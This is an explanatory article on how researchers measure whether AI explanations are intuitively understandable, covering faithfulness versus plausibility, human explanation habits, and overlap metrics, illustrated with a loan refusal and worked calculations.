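# How to measure whether an AI explanation is intuitively understandable

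## What would it mean to understand an AI explanation intuitively?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a model gave the output it did. MYCIN, a medical program from the early 1970s, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. A modern neural network learns its behaviour from data and stores it in millions or billions of numbers, so it has no such rules to list. Researchers have invented many substitutes, including coloured images, tables of weights and written explanations.

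Researchers have not agreed on how to tell whether people understand AI explanations. According to *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth reviewed 160 publications on evaluating explainable AI and found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed measuring.

### One loan refusal in five formats

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and owes £8,000 on credit cards. The bank could explain the refusal in at least five ways. The two incomes used here, £30,000 and £45,000, come from the loan example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), and the other figures are made up.

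| Format | What the applicant reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Income −0.42, card debt −0.31, no missed payments +0.20 | A tool such as LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results |
| Rule | If income is below £45,000 and card debt is above £5,000, refuse | An algorithm searches for a short set of if-then conditions that reproduces the model's decisions as closely as possible |
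| Counterfactual | With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan | An algorithm searches for the smallest change to the application that turns the refusal into an offer |
| Similar past case | An earlier customer who earned £31,000 and owed £7,500 fell behind on repayments | An algorithm searches the bank's past data for the closest match |
| Sentence | Your income is low for the debt you already carry | A language model writes it: either the model that made the decision or a separate text generator that learned from explanations people wrote |

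Feature weights are a kind of feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For a photograph, the inputs are pixels, and software usually shows the numbers as colours over the image. This is called a saliency map, or heat map.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal one as the smallest such change, but point out that a single refusal can have several counterfactual explanations. Under the rule in the table, the applicant could have secured the loan by paying off £3,000 of card debt or by having a higher income. The more useful advice depends on what the applicant can change.

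Designers often choose an explanation's format to suit the reader. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) describes a credit-approval case in which data scientists get rules, loan officers get examples of typical past customers, and customers get contrastive explanations, which are closely related to counterfactuals. An algorithm called ProtoDash selects the past customers. According to *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), it finds people with a similar profile whose repayment records fit the model's prediction for the current applicant. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) also expect people affected by a decision to find examples and counterfactuals more intuitive than accounts of a model's internals. This advice to designers still needs to be tested on readers.

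### Correct, quick and without training

An AI explanation is intuitively understandable to the extent that people without training can correctly grasp what it conveys about the AI, quickly and with little effort. The emphasis on speed and effort comes from psychology. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of intuition as thinking "automatically and quickly, with little or no effort". It calls for intuitive explanations to be simple, quick to interpret and coherent with what the reader already knows. Its system explains image classifications with line drawings, on the grounds that a saliency map often shows people where to look but not why that spot matters.

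Coherence with prior knowledge is risky to reward, though, because it makes an explanation easier to take in whether or not the explanation is right about the model. Correctness must therefore be a separate requirement, and researchers can't infer it from how sure people feel. When Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested 455 people on heat maps in *See What I Mean?*, average accuracy was 51% and average confidence was 73%. Conversely, a patient reader could trace a decision tree with more than twenty nested branches to the right answer, but Labarta and colleagues give such a tree as their example of an explanation that is hard to read.

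Training matters because every format has conventions. An applicant who sees −0.31 beside "card debt" has to know that a minus sign counts against the loan and have some sense of whether 0.31 is a lot. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people about fictional automated decisions, including loan refusals. One participant could not see why existing debts counted for minus 7 and thought the number was out of proportion. Another understood each point in an explanation but not how the points fitted together.

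### The explanation, the model and the decision

A person who reads the counterfactual and says "I understand" may mean several things. They may understand the explanation, and know that a £45,000 income would have changed the outcome. They may understand the model well enough to predict its decision on a neighbour's application. Or they may just agree that the refusal was right.

Studies can easily confuse understanding a decision with agreeing with it. Binns and colleagues asked people to rate statements such as "I understand the process by which the decision was made". In early testing, people took these statements to be indirectly asking whether they agreed with the decision, so the researchers added a separate statement about agreement and put it first. Even then, one interviewee claimed to understand why a computer had denied a young man cheap car insurance, on the grounds that young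 men have more accidents. The interviewee could have held that belief about drivers without any explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) separates the two in principle, holding that the reader's goal is to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is.

A person can also understand an explanation without understanding the model. Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactuals partly because they don't require explaining the model's internal logic. A counterfactual describes only how the decision depended on outside facts, so an applicant can understand it fully while learning little about the model as a whole. Labarta and colleagues also distinguish *understandability*, a property of the explanation that a designer can improve with clearer colours or fewer branches, from *understanding*, which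 happens in the reader. The reader has to perceive the explanation, make sense of its content and then connect it to the model's behaviour, and can go wrong at any of these steps.

A reader who fully understands an explanation has a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works that they can use to predict and explain what it does. The model need not include the system's inner workings. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can master without knowing the thermodynamics of cooling. But the model must let the reader answer what-if questions, such as what will happen if they turn a dial or reapply for a loan with less debt. Stumpf and colleagues contrast a driver's shallow mental model of a car with a mechanic's deep one. A model like the driver's is usually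 enough for a loan applicant.

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, turn understanding into something an experimenter can check. They propose to treat it as a set of abilities, which they group into six clusters. Applied to the loan, these are:

- Recognizing: knowing what a piece of information stands for, for example that −0.31 is a mark against the applicant.
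- Assessing: judging whether an output or the reasoning behind it is adequate, for example noticing that the model relied on ethnicity.
- Predicting: estimating what the model will decide about a given application.
- Intervening: acting to get a result, as when the applicant pays off enough debt to qualify or a developer alters the model.
- Explaining: giving the causes of the refusal, or describing how the model's parts produced it.
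- Designing: specifying the parts of such a model and how they work together, well enough to build it.

Abilities later in the list tend to be harder, though the order isn't strict. Someone might be able to explain how a refusal came about but not know enough about banking to assess it.

One objection to this account is that a person can understand something without having the words to explain it. Another is that a person can appear to have the ability without the understanding, by repeating an explanation or by guessing. Guesses are often right with a loan model, which has only two possible outputs. Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not capture all of understanding, but they think careful tests can detect repetition and guessing by asking people to put the explanation in their own words or to predict the outcome in a range of altered cases. They would exclude self-reports, which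 cannot separate a sense of understanding from the real ability. Stumpf and colleagues would keep self-reports alongside the objective tests, because the gap between the two shows who is overconfident and likely to rely on the system too much.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An applicant might understand an explanation completely and still come away misled, because the explanation was wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible it looks to people, faithful or not. (An explanation may also be true as far as it goes and omit most of what drove the decision, which is a failure of comprehensiveness.)

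*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels in its written explanation. The physician finds this medically sensible and accepts the prediction, but the model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit or on the weekday of the appointment. The explanation was plausible and easy to understand, but unfaithful. If it had instead cited the days since the last visit, it would have been faithful and just as easy to understand, but so implausible that the physician would have questioned the prediction.

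An explanation can also be faithful without being understandable. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a pupil who asks a language model for the value of 5!. A faithful account of how the model arrived at 120 might involve memorised text or a process unlike human arithmetic, and would not help the pupil. The ordinary working, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, is a better lesson even if the model did not calculate the answer that way.

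Asking people whether an explanation seems good measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from users' success at a task. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted content words, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasons. Because every explanation simplifies and loses information, they propose grading faithfulness by degree instead of labelling explanations faithful or unfaithful.

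### Content overlap and process match

When researchers compare an explanation with human understanding, they may be comparing what the explanation points to or how people have to use it. Content overlap, the first of these, is how much a machine explanation points to the same things as a person's explanation of the same case. For example, an experienced loan officer might mark income and card debt as the entries in a loan file that justify a refusal. If the model's largest weights also fall on income and card debt, the overlap is high. Dhar and colleagues cite studies that compared model explanations with human annotations and eye-tracking records. There are several formulas for scoring such comparisons.

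Process match is how well the steps needed to use an explanation fit the steps people take unprompted. To use the weights, the applicant must add positive and negative numbers and compare the total with a threshold the table does not show. To use the counterfactual, the applicant compares two incomes. When Binns and colleagues interviewed people, several restated the system's reasoning aloud as rules, and others checked whether the computer had reasoned the way they would have. A rule would presumably have suited the first group well, though we can't tell from 19 interviews how common restating reasoning as rules is.

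Popowski and colleagues tested a related idea on 1,250 people. Each participant saw a social media feed ordered by one of 25 algorithms, with no information about how the algorithm worked, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Predictions were most accurate when the algorithm followed a concept that people readily recognised, that was a single coherent idea, and that the algorithm applied as the person would. If any of these conditions failed, accuracy was close to chance, even for algorithms as simple as counting terms. Algorithms built on large language models were predictable when they met all three. Matching people's own concepts therefore mattered more than using a simple algorithm. However, this supports process match only indirectly, because participants had no explanations to use, and because a brain and a language model can agree about which posts are political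 while taking entirely different steps.

Neither kind of match proves that a reader has understood. A researcher can calculate content overlap without showing the explanation to anyone, and a high score may reflect only plausibility. The false epilepsy explanation would overlap well with a doctor's reasons, while the true one would hardly overlap at all. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly oppose using human reference answers to test faithfulness, because these answers record what people think the model *should* do.

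The problem with process match is that people can reach a wrong conclusion by familiar steps. An applicant who reads that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan may naturally conclude that the bank never lends to anyone who earns less. This is false under the rule in the table, because someone who earns £30,000 and has a small card debt gets the loan. The applicant forgot that the counterfactual held everything except income fixed.

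Asking the reader what the model will decide about somebody who earns £30,000 and owes £2,000 would expose the mistake. Researchers therefore also use prediction tests, which probe people's mental models directly by asking them what the model will do with a new or altered input. These tests are most informative when the model does something surprising, because readers can often predict a sensible model's decisions by asking what a sensible banker would do.

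### Why it matters for oversight

Speith and colleagues argue that human oversight of an AI system is only possible if certain people understand it. They add that the proposal for the European AI Act makes a general demand for "sufficient understanding" without specifying what those people must be able to do. In their example, an auditor who checks a hiring system for fairness has to assess the statistics of its past behaviour and predict that it will continue to behave that way. Stumpf and colleagues likewise count the auditor's actual understanding among the most important measures for an audit, along with the faithfulness of the explanations and the range of cases they cover.

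Language models make the overseer's job harder because they write well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations from these models can hide spurious correlations and unsupported use of evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same worry about tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. A description of a model deciding to soften bad news is easy to understand and highly plausible, but it could still be unfaithful. The paper proposes using a check that could refute the description. For instance, some explanation methods produce the same output after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers, which shows that those methods explain nothing about the model.

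## How do people explain decisions when no format is given to them?

Judging process match requires knowing how people explain things when nobody hands them a table of weights or a counterfactual to work from. Psychologists have a well-tried way of finding out, which carries over to AI decisions in four steps:

1. Show people a decision and the facts of the case, such as a loan application and the bank's refusal, but no machine explanation whose wording they could borrow.
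2. Ask them why the decision came out as it did, and let them answer in their own words.
3. Code the answers, which means sorting them into types by written definitions. Ideally two people code the same answers separately, so that the researchers can see how often they agree.
4. Ask a second group of people to rate the answers without telling them the types.

The explanations people write show which kinds come to mind, while ratings show which kinds people like to receive. The two can differ because people may welcome a long explanation that they would find tedious to write.

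The wording of the question also affects how people explain things. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of research from philosophy and the social sciences, gives the example of asking why a pen contains ink. One person may answer that somebody filled it and another that pens are for writing, and both are right. Coders also have to decide how much attention to pay to phrasing. In research by Malle and colleagues that Miller describes, people explained six things they had recently done, and coders noted whether each reason stood alone or came with a marker such as "thinks". A speaker who says that a woman went back indoors because the key is in the house seems to agree with her about where it is, but may not if they say she *thinks* the key is in the house.

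### Explaining what a self-driving car did

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this method to build the HEADD dataset (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions). The researchers made 14 animated videos of traffic seen from above, each 5 to 15 seconds long. In one, a blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. Each of 54 participants watched seven videos, learned where the blue car was heading and answered four questions about it. The researchers called it a self-driving car to half of the participants and simply a car to the rest.

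People could word their answers freely, but each question asked for a particular type of explanation. The examples below paraphrase answers about the pedestrian video.

| Type | What the question asked for | Example answer | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What the car did | It turned right and waited for the pedestrians to cross | Not rated |
| Teleological (by purpose) | Why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal | To obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe | 4.8 |
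| Mechanistic | How the situation influenced the car | Two pedestrians were waiting, and the sharp turn required it to slow down | 4.78 |
| Counterfactual | What changes to the scene would make the car act differently | Without pedestrians, it could have sped up immediately | 4.33 |

The researchers kept 1,347 usable answers, of which 986 answered the teleological, mechanistic or counterfactual question. A second group of 382 people rated these 986 answers. Each rater took a short lesson on types of explanation, passed a quiz on it, and then judged 13 explanations of a single video.

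Gyevnar and colleagues did not code the answers by hand. Instead, the raters scored how far each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, with the actions of other road users, and with the road layout or traffic laws. They also marked whether it was contrastive. Finally, they rated how satisfying, detailed and complete it seemed, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into one quality score because they were so highly correlated. (A rating of completeness records an impression, not how much of the car's decision process the explanation covered.)

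Raters scored 719 of the 986 explanations (73%) as combining at least two types. Even among the 361 plain descriptions, 138 contained phrases that the researchers took as signs of purpose. But the most common of these phrases was "wait to", which is weak evidence that the writer had an intention in mind.

Raters scored answers to the teleological and mechanistic questions higher in quality than answers to the counterfactual question. The difference was small (regression coefficients of 0.09 for teleological answers and 0.10 for mechanistic ones), but it remained when the researchers controlled for length. Raters generally preferred longer explanations, yet the counterfactual answers were the longest, at about 25 words on average.

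The best predictor of an explanation's quality was how much it seemed to deal with the car's goals, desires or intentions. This held for answers to all three questions, so a mechanistic answer that also mentioned a purpose tended to score higher on quality. How much an explanation seemed to deal with goals, desires or intentions was also the best predictor of whether raters thought it helped them judge when to trust the car. It made no detectable difference whether the writer had been explaining a self-driving car or an ordinary one.

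The low ratings for counterfactuals are hard to interpret. The writers had to say how the scene could change, but the raters judged how well each answer explained the car's behavior, so an answer could do what the writers were asked and still be rated poorly. The link between purpose and quality may be inflated, because the same people scored both and a general liking for an explanation could have raised both scores.

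The result also conflicts with research on simpler systems. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, reports that people rate counterfactual explanations of AI decisions as more helpful than causal ones, although both improve people's predictions by about the same amount. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people want to hear about a car's goals because they see a car in traffic as an agent, but don't see a simple blood alcohol calculator that way. They collected only ratings, so their study doesn't show whether hearing about goals helps people predict what the car will do.

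### Explanations that state only mechanisms

Most explanation tools trace how inputs led to an output. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution tool, might show that a pedestrian's position contributed heavily to a decision to brake, but Gyevnar and colleagues point out that it has no straightforward way to express the purpose of braking. They also note that a credit applicant may reasonably expect an explanation that refers to the bank's financial goals, but a list of weights on income and card debt does not mention those goals.

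In the driving study, mechanistic answers scored as well as teleological ones, but they cited pedestrians and road markings, which anyone watching the video could see, and many also mentioned a purpose. A table of numerical weights contains no visible causes and no purpose. The study therefore gives designers more reason to add a purpose to a mechanistic explanation than to replace the mechanism with a purpose.

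A purpose alone would not help the loan applicant much, because the bank wants its money back from everybody, and this goal explains both its offers and its refusals. Talk of purposes can also mislead people. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a sentence such as "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" encourages people to treat the car as human, and that after an accident a company could use such language to draw attention away from the car's designers.

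### Contrast

The applicant wants to know why the bank refused *this* application when it accepts others. Miller concludes from the research he reviews that everyday explanations are nearly always contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative, which philosophers call the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but not when it is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

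In an experiment that Miller describes, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. Those describing the robots mentioned more features overall, while those explaining concentrated on the features that set one category apart from another. By this standard, a long list of feature weights is closer to a description than to an explanation.

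People who think about alternatives don't necessarily talk about them, so counterfactual explanations may not be the natural format. In McEleney and Byrne (2006), people who were asked to write a diary entry about a fictional series of events wrote twice as many causal explanations ("I haven't made friends because I didn't go to the party") as counterfactual ones ("I would have made friends if I had gone").

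People can also name different causes in the two kinds of sentence. In an experiment that Byrne describes, a friend can win chocolates by solving a multiplication problem in her head within 30 seconds. She chooses one of two sealed envelopes, finds a hard problem inside and fails. People who completed the sentence "it wouldn't have happened if…" tended to mention her choice of envelope, which was within her control. People who completed "it happened because…" mentioned things outside her control, such as the time limit or the lack of pen and paper, as often as things within it. Researchers who collect human explanations of a loan refusal could therefore get card debt or the bank's threshold as the main cause, depending on which opening they give people to complete.

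### Selecting a few causes

People also leave out most of what they know. Miller cites a story by Kahneman and Tversky, only a few paragraphs long, in which a Mr Jones dies in a car crash. A diagram of the story has more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the crash, yet people name only a few when they explain it. They tend to choose the unusual ones. In one version Mr Jones took an unusual route home, and in another he took his normal route but left early. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to complete an "if only" sentence on behalf of his family, they tended to change the route in the first version and the departure time in the second.

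Social rules also influence which causes people select. In another experiment in Miller's review, two people each took a pen, and none were left. One had permission to take pens, and the other, a professor, did not. Participants rated the professor's action as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage. In a case with a good outcome, an intern without permission and a doctor with permission both approved a drug for a patient, who recovered because of the double dose. Participants rated the intern's action as only a slightly stronger cause of the recovery. People seem partly to be assigning blame when they name a cause. If a loan applicant had once broken a repayment agreement, many people would probably give that as the reason for a refusal, even if the model had given more weight to income.

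People may also leave a cause out of an explanation because of causal discounting, which means believing less in one cause after learning of another that could have produced the same effect. Rumain and colleagues (1983) told people that if it rained the lawn was wet, and that the lawn was wet. Many concluded that it had rained, but far fewer did when also told that a sprinkler would make the lawn wet. This caution is sensible because the sprinkler alone could have wet the lawn. But people may go further and rule out rain, even though it could have rained with the sprinkler on. Similarly, an applicant who knows about a missed payment may dismiss low income as a reason for the refusal when the model used both.

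Miller distinguishes discounting from backgrounding, in which people accept a cause but don't bother to mention it. For example, people attribute the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger to faulty seals rather than to oxygen in the air, though the explosion needed both. Anyone who codes free explanations therefore can't tell from the text alone whether the writer rejected a missing cause or took it for granted. A follow-up question about that cause would show which.

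### First thoughts and the illusion of explanatory depth

The explanation that comes to mind first may be wrong. Thorstad and Wolff (2016) had participants ride a lift to their laboratory with an accomplice standing at the back. Whenever the doors began to close, the accomplice moved his hands apart and the doors reopened, because a second accomplice outside was secretly pressing the button. Most participants later described the ride as if the man had opened the doors with his hands. They tended to rate how far they had felt this "for a moment" between "somewhat" and "very much so", but they tended to rate how far they had ultimately concluded it as only "somewhat".

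Intuitive explanations draw on quick cues, such as one event closely following another, while reflective explanations draw on slower thought about how something could work. If researchers record only people's first answers, they may rate an explanation format highly because it matches a mistaken answer. They could instead ask for an immediate answer and then a considered one, and compare the format with both.

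Even people who consider their answers tend to overestimate what they know, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, cylinder locks and helicopters. The first ratings were towards the top of the scale. They fell after people tried to write a step-by-step explanation of each device, and fell again after a diagnostic question, such as how to pick the lock or how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. After reading an expert's account, people judged their original understanding to have been shallow.

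Asking people for explanations can change the understanding that researchers are trying to record, so researchers should ask people to rate their own understanding both before and after they explain. The size of the change may depend on what people are explaining. Cadario and colleagues (2021) found that explaining how a doctor recognises skin cancer made people more aware of the gaps in their understanding than explaining how an AI system does it, possibly because they had claimed to know less about the AI beforehand.

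### When the output is a surprise

People ask for explanations mainly when something unexpected happens, according to Miller. Interviews in *EUCA* (2021) support this for AI. When a prediction matched their expectations, some participants accepted it without looking further, and one said checking explanations would be a waste of time. A few still wanted reasons, for instance to feel more confident about a house valuation.

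In *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021), Riveiro and Thill tested whether expectations also change the *kind* of explanation people need. They showed 181 people the outputs of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, along with explanations. Factual explanations gave the reasons for the category it chose, and counterfactual ones gave the reasons it chose that category instead of another. They predicted, in line with the research on contrast, that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and counterfactual ones would suit surprising outputs. Factual explanations did suit expected outputs. Neither kind seemed appropriate for surprising outputs, though the counterfactual explanations appeared to contain some of what people needed.

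Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, asked people what explanation they would want for a system's output. When the output was expected, most wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted to know which features of the text had led to it. When the output was unexpected, people who chose from a list of options agreed less with one another, while people who answered in their own words slightly preferred an account of how the system's internal workings had produced it. Participants in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) similarly preferred more detailed explanations when a robot did something unexpected, because they wanted to understand how it had made the decision.

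Both results suggest that a surprised reader wants to know more about how the system works, which a short counterfactual leaves out. They also limit what the driving study can show, because most of its videos contained sensible driving that few viewers would have questioned. A collection of human explanations should cover errors and odd decisions, and record what each person expected to happen.

### Is human explanation the right yardstick?

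There are good reasons to doubt that machines should explain themselves as people do. The people who explained the blue car's behavior were guessing from the outside, and they gave reasons a human driver might have. A neural network might brake because of a pattern in the image that no driver would notice. An explanation that imitated a human one would then be plausible but unfaithful, like the false epilepsy explanation.

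People also explain things to persuade, assign blame or make a good impression. Miller accepts that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win a user's trust. He acknowledges that the explainer's goal then differs from the listener's, which is to understand the decision. A bank that chose its explanations this way would be misleading its customers.

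One argument for comparing AI explanations with human ones is that the readers are people in both cases. Heider and Simmel found in 1944 that people attributed beliefs and desires even to moving shapes, and *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people reason about AI as they do about other people, by projecting their own beliefs onto it. Readers will bring these habits to any format. Designers who ignore them must rely on their own sense of what makes a good explanation, as Miller thinks most explainable AI researchers already do.

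A reasonable compromise is to base the form of a machine's explanation on human explanations and take its content from the model. The explanation would, for example, address the alternative the reader had in mind and give the purpose of the decision alongside its causes. But choosing which two of thirty causes to mention affects both form and content. A loan officer who held an applicant's ethnicity against them would probably mention only the card debt. If a model used ethnicity in the same way, that would be the cause an auditor most needed to see.

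## How is the overlap between a machine's explanation and a person's calculated?

To calculate content overlap, researchers need a person's explanation and a machine's explanation of the same decision, in the same form. People mark the parts of the input that they think justify the decision, usually words in a text or regions of a picture. A feature attribution method scores every word or pixel, and the researchers keep those with the highest scores. A short formula then compares the two sets. Most of the difficulty is in the earlier choices, such as what to ask people to mark and how many words or pixels to keep.

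### What people mark

Researchers who work on text call a person's marked words a rationale. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 40 collections of texts with human rationales, including film reviews, court cases, medical records and hate speech. Experts marked some of the collections and crowd workers marked others. For simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, asking for a rationale at most doubled the time people needed.

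The words people mark depend on the instructions researchers give them. A few projects asked for every word that supported the label, but most asked only for enough text to justify it, such as a short, coherent passage. A person who follows the second instruction will skip words they would agree are relevant, and an explanation method that highlights those words will get a lower overlap score.

Even people with the same instructions often disagree. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that agreement between annotators tends to be low, though usually better than chance. In one collection of legal documents, some annotators marked a whole line of reasoning and others marked the bare minimum. Researchers should therefore compare the overlap between machine and person with the overlap between people, because even a person can't get a perfect score.

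Free written explanations are harder to score because their words don't have to appear in the input. In 2025, Gyevnar and colleagues collected driving explanations of this kind.

### A worked example

Suppose a loan applicant attaches this 24-word note: "I lost my job in March and missed two card payments, but I have found new work and will repay it all by June."

A loan officer marks six words as reasons for refusal: *lost*, *job*, *missed*, *two*, *card* and *payments*. A feature attribution method scores all 24 words, and the eight with the highest scores, in order, are *missed*, *lost*, *payments*, *June*, *card*, *March*, *but* and *repay*. The two sets have four words in common and ten distinct words in total. In the formulas below, G is the person's set, S is the machine's set, and bars around a set mean the number of words in it.

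| Score | Formula | In words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (IoU) | \|G ∩ S\| / \|G ∪ S\| | Shared words as a share of all words in either set | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Precision | \|G ∩ S\| / \|S\| | Share of the machine's words that the person also marked | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Recall | \|G ∩ S\| / \|G\| | Share of the person's words that the machine also marked | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | A balance of precision and recall | 8/14 = 0.57 |

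Precision falls when the machine highlights words the person ignored, and recall falls when it misses words the person chose. IoU and F1 penalise both errors. They also contain the same information, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). A study that reports an F1 of 0.57 has found no more overlap than one that reports an IoU of 0.40. (IoU also goes by the name Jaccard index, and F1 by the name Dice score.)

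For comparison, eight words picked at random from the note would include two of the loan officer's on average, and two shared words give an IoU of 0.17.

All four scores treat a word as either marked or unmarked. Rank correlation compares the whole order of importance instead. Suppose the loan officer ranks five entries in the application as income, card debt, missed payments, years in the job and postcode, while the machine's order is card debt, income, missed payments, postcode and years in the job. Spearman's formula takes the difference d between the two ranks of each entry, and n is the number of entries:

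ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Four entries differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. A value of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed.

Rank correlation needs no cut-off but requires ranks, and most people who annotate texts give only yes-or-no marks. Researchers can pool the marks of many people and rank each word by how many of them marked it. A swap at the bottom of the list also lowers the score exactly as much as the same swap at the top, although the top matters far more to the decision.

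### How the cut-off changes the score

In the example, keeping eight of the machine's words was an arbitrary choice. The table shows the results for other cut-offs, assuming *job* ranks tenth in the machine's order and *two* ranks below twelfth.

| Machine words kept | Shared words | IoU | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
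| 8 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

IoU ranges from 0.25 to 0.57, even though the model, the attribution scores and the loan officer's marks are the same in every row. Recall alone is especially easy to inflate, because a method that highlights everything has perfect recall.

Researchers have used many different cut-offs. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) used three in *Shared Interest*. For one attribution method, they kept the pixels that scored more than one standard deviation above the image's average. For LIME, they kept the five image patches that most supported the output. For text, they added words in order of importance until the model could make its prediction from those words alone with 85% confidence. The third rule has the advantage of tying the cut-off to the model's behaviour. Researchers should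 fix the rule before they see the human marks, or report results for a range of cut-offs.

### Combining overlap with whether the model was right

A researcher can't decide what to do next from an overlap score alone. Boggust and colleagues combined IoU, precision and recall with whether the model's prediction was correct to sort its decisions into eight cases. The examples in the table are photographs for which they used LIME to explain the model's predictions.

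| Overlap | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | *Human aligned*: the highlights cover the trailer truck | *Confuser*: the highlights cover a vehicle labelled "moped", but the model predicts "motor scooter" |
| High precision, low recall | *Sufficient subset*: only the tractor's tyre | *Insufficient subset*: two dogs' faces in a photo labelled "shopping cart" |
| High recall, low precision | *Context dependent*: the streetcar and its tracks | *Context confusion*: a truck and the field beside it, which the model calls a harvester |
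| Low IoU | *Sufficient context*: a helmet, from which the model correctly predicts "snowmobile" | *Distractor*: a church behind the moped, so the model predicts "church" |

The most useful cases are often those where the model was right for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. An accuracy score counts the helmet photograph as a success, but the model might fail on a snowmobile without a helmeted rider. In the confuser case, the problem may instead be the label, because a moped and a motor scooter are so alike.

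Boggust and colleagues spent 30 minutes with a dermatologist reviewing a model that classified skin lesions as cancerous or benign. Sorting by case brought up many correct "benign" predictions for which LIME had highlighted objects outside the lesion. These objects appeared only in the benign training images, so the model could use them as a shortcut that would fail in a clinic. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many such images there were.

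This was a demonstration with one doctor, and it relied on LIME explaining the model accurately. The human side of the comparison was also fairly crude, because the lesion outlines and vehicle boxes mark where an object is, which may differ from what a person would use to recognise it.

### Highlighted words and perceived helpfulness

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared human and machine highlights on questions about short passages of text. They first asked 40 people to answer questions and explain their answers. They collected 74 highlights and 82 written explanations, and 60 of the written ones just copied or paraphrased the passage.

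The researchers then applied two attribution methods, integrated gradients and conservative LRP, to BERT, an early language model with about 335 million parameters. Overlap with the human highlights was about 21% to 24% for integrated gradients and 16% to 22% for conservative LRP. Overlap was higher when the person and the model were both right or both wrong.

Pafla and colleagues calculated these percentages by looking only at the words people had highlighted and averaging how close the machine's score for each came to 1. Unlike IoU, this measure ignores any extra words the machine highlighted, so it resembles recall. The results also depended on the cut-off. Integrated gradients overlapped with people's highlights more than conservative LRP did when all words counted, but less when only the top 15 counted.

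In the final part of the study, 136 other people judged whether answers were correct. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, with one type of explanation or none, and was told that everything came from an AI. They rated human highlights as more helpful than those from either machine method, and the gap with integrated gradients was 1.2 points out of 5. But highlighting just the answer in the passage did about as well as the human highlights.

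Higher ratings did not lead to better judgements. People shown integrated gradients judged 81% of answers correctly, compared with 72% for people shown human highlights and 79% for people shown no highlights. These differences were not statistically significant, but with about 15 people per group the study could have missed small effects. Across the study, people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38), partly because the study was designed so that half the answers were wrong.

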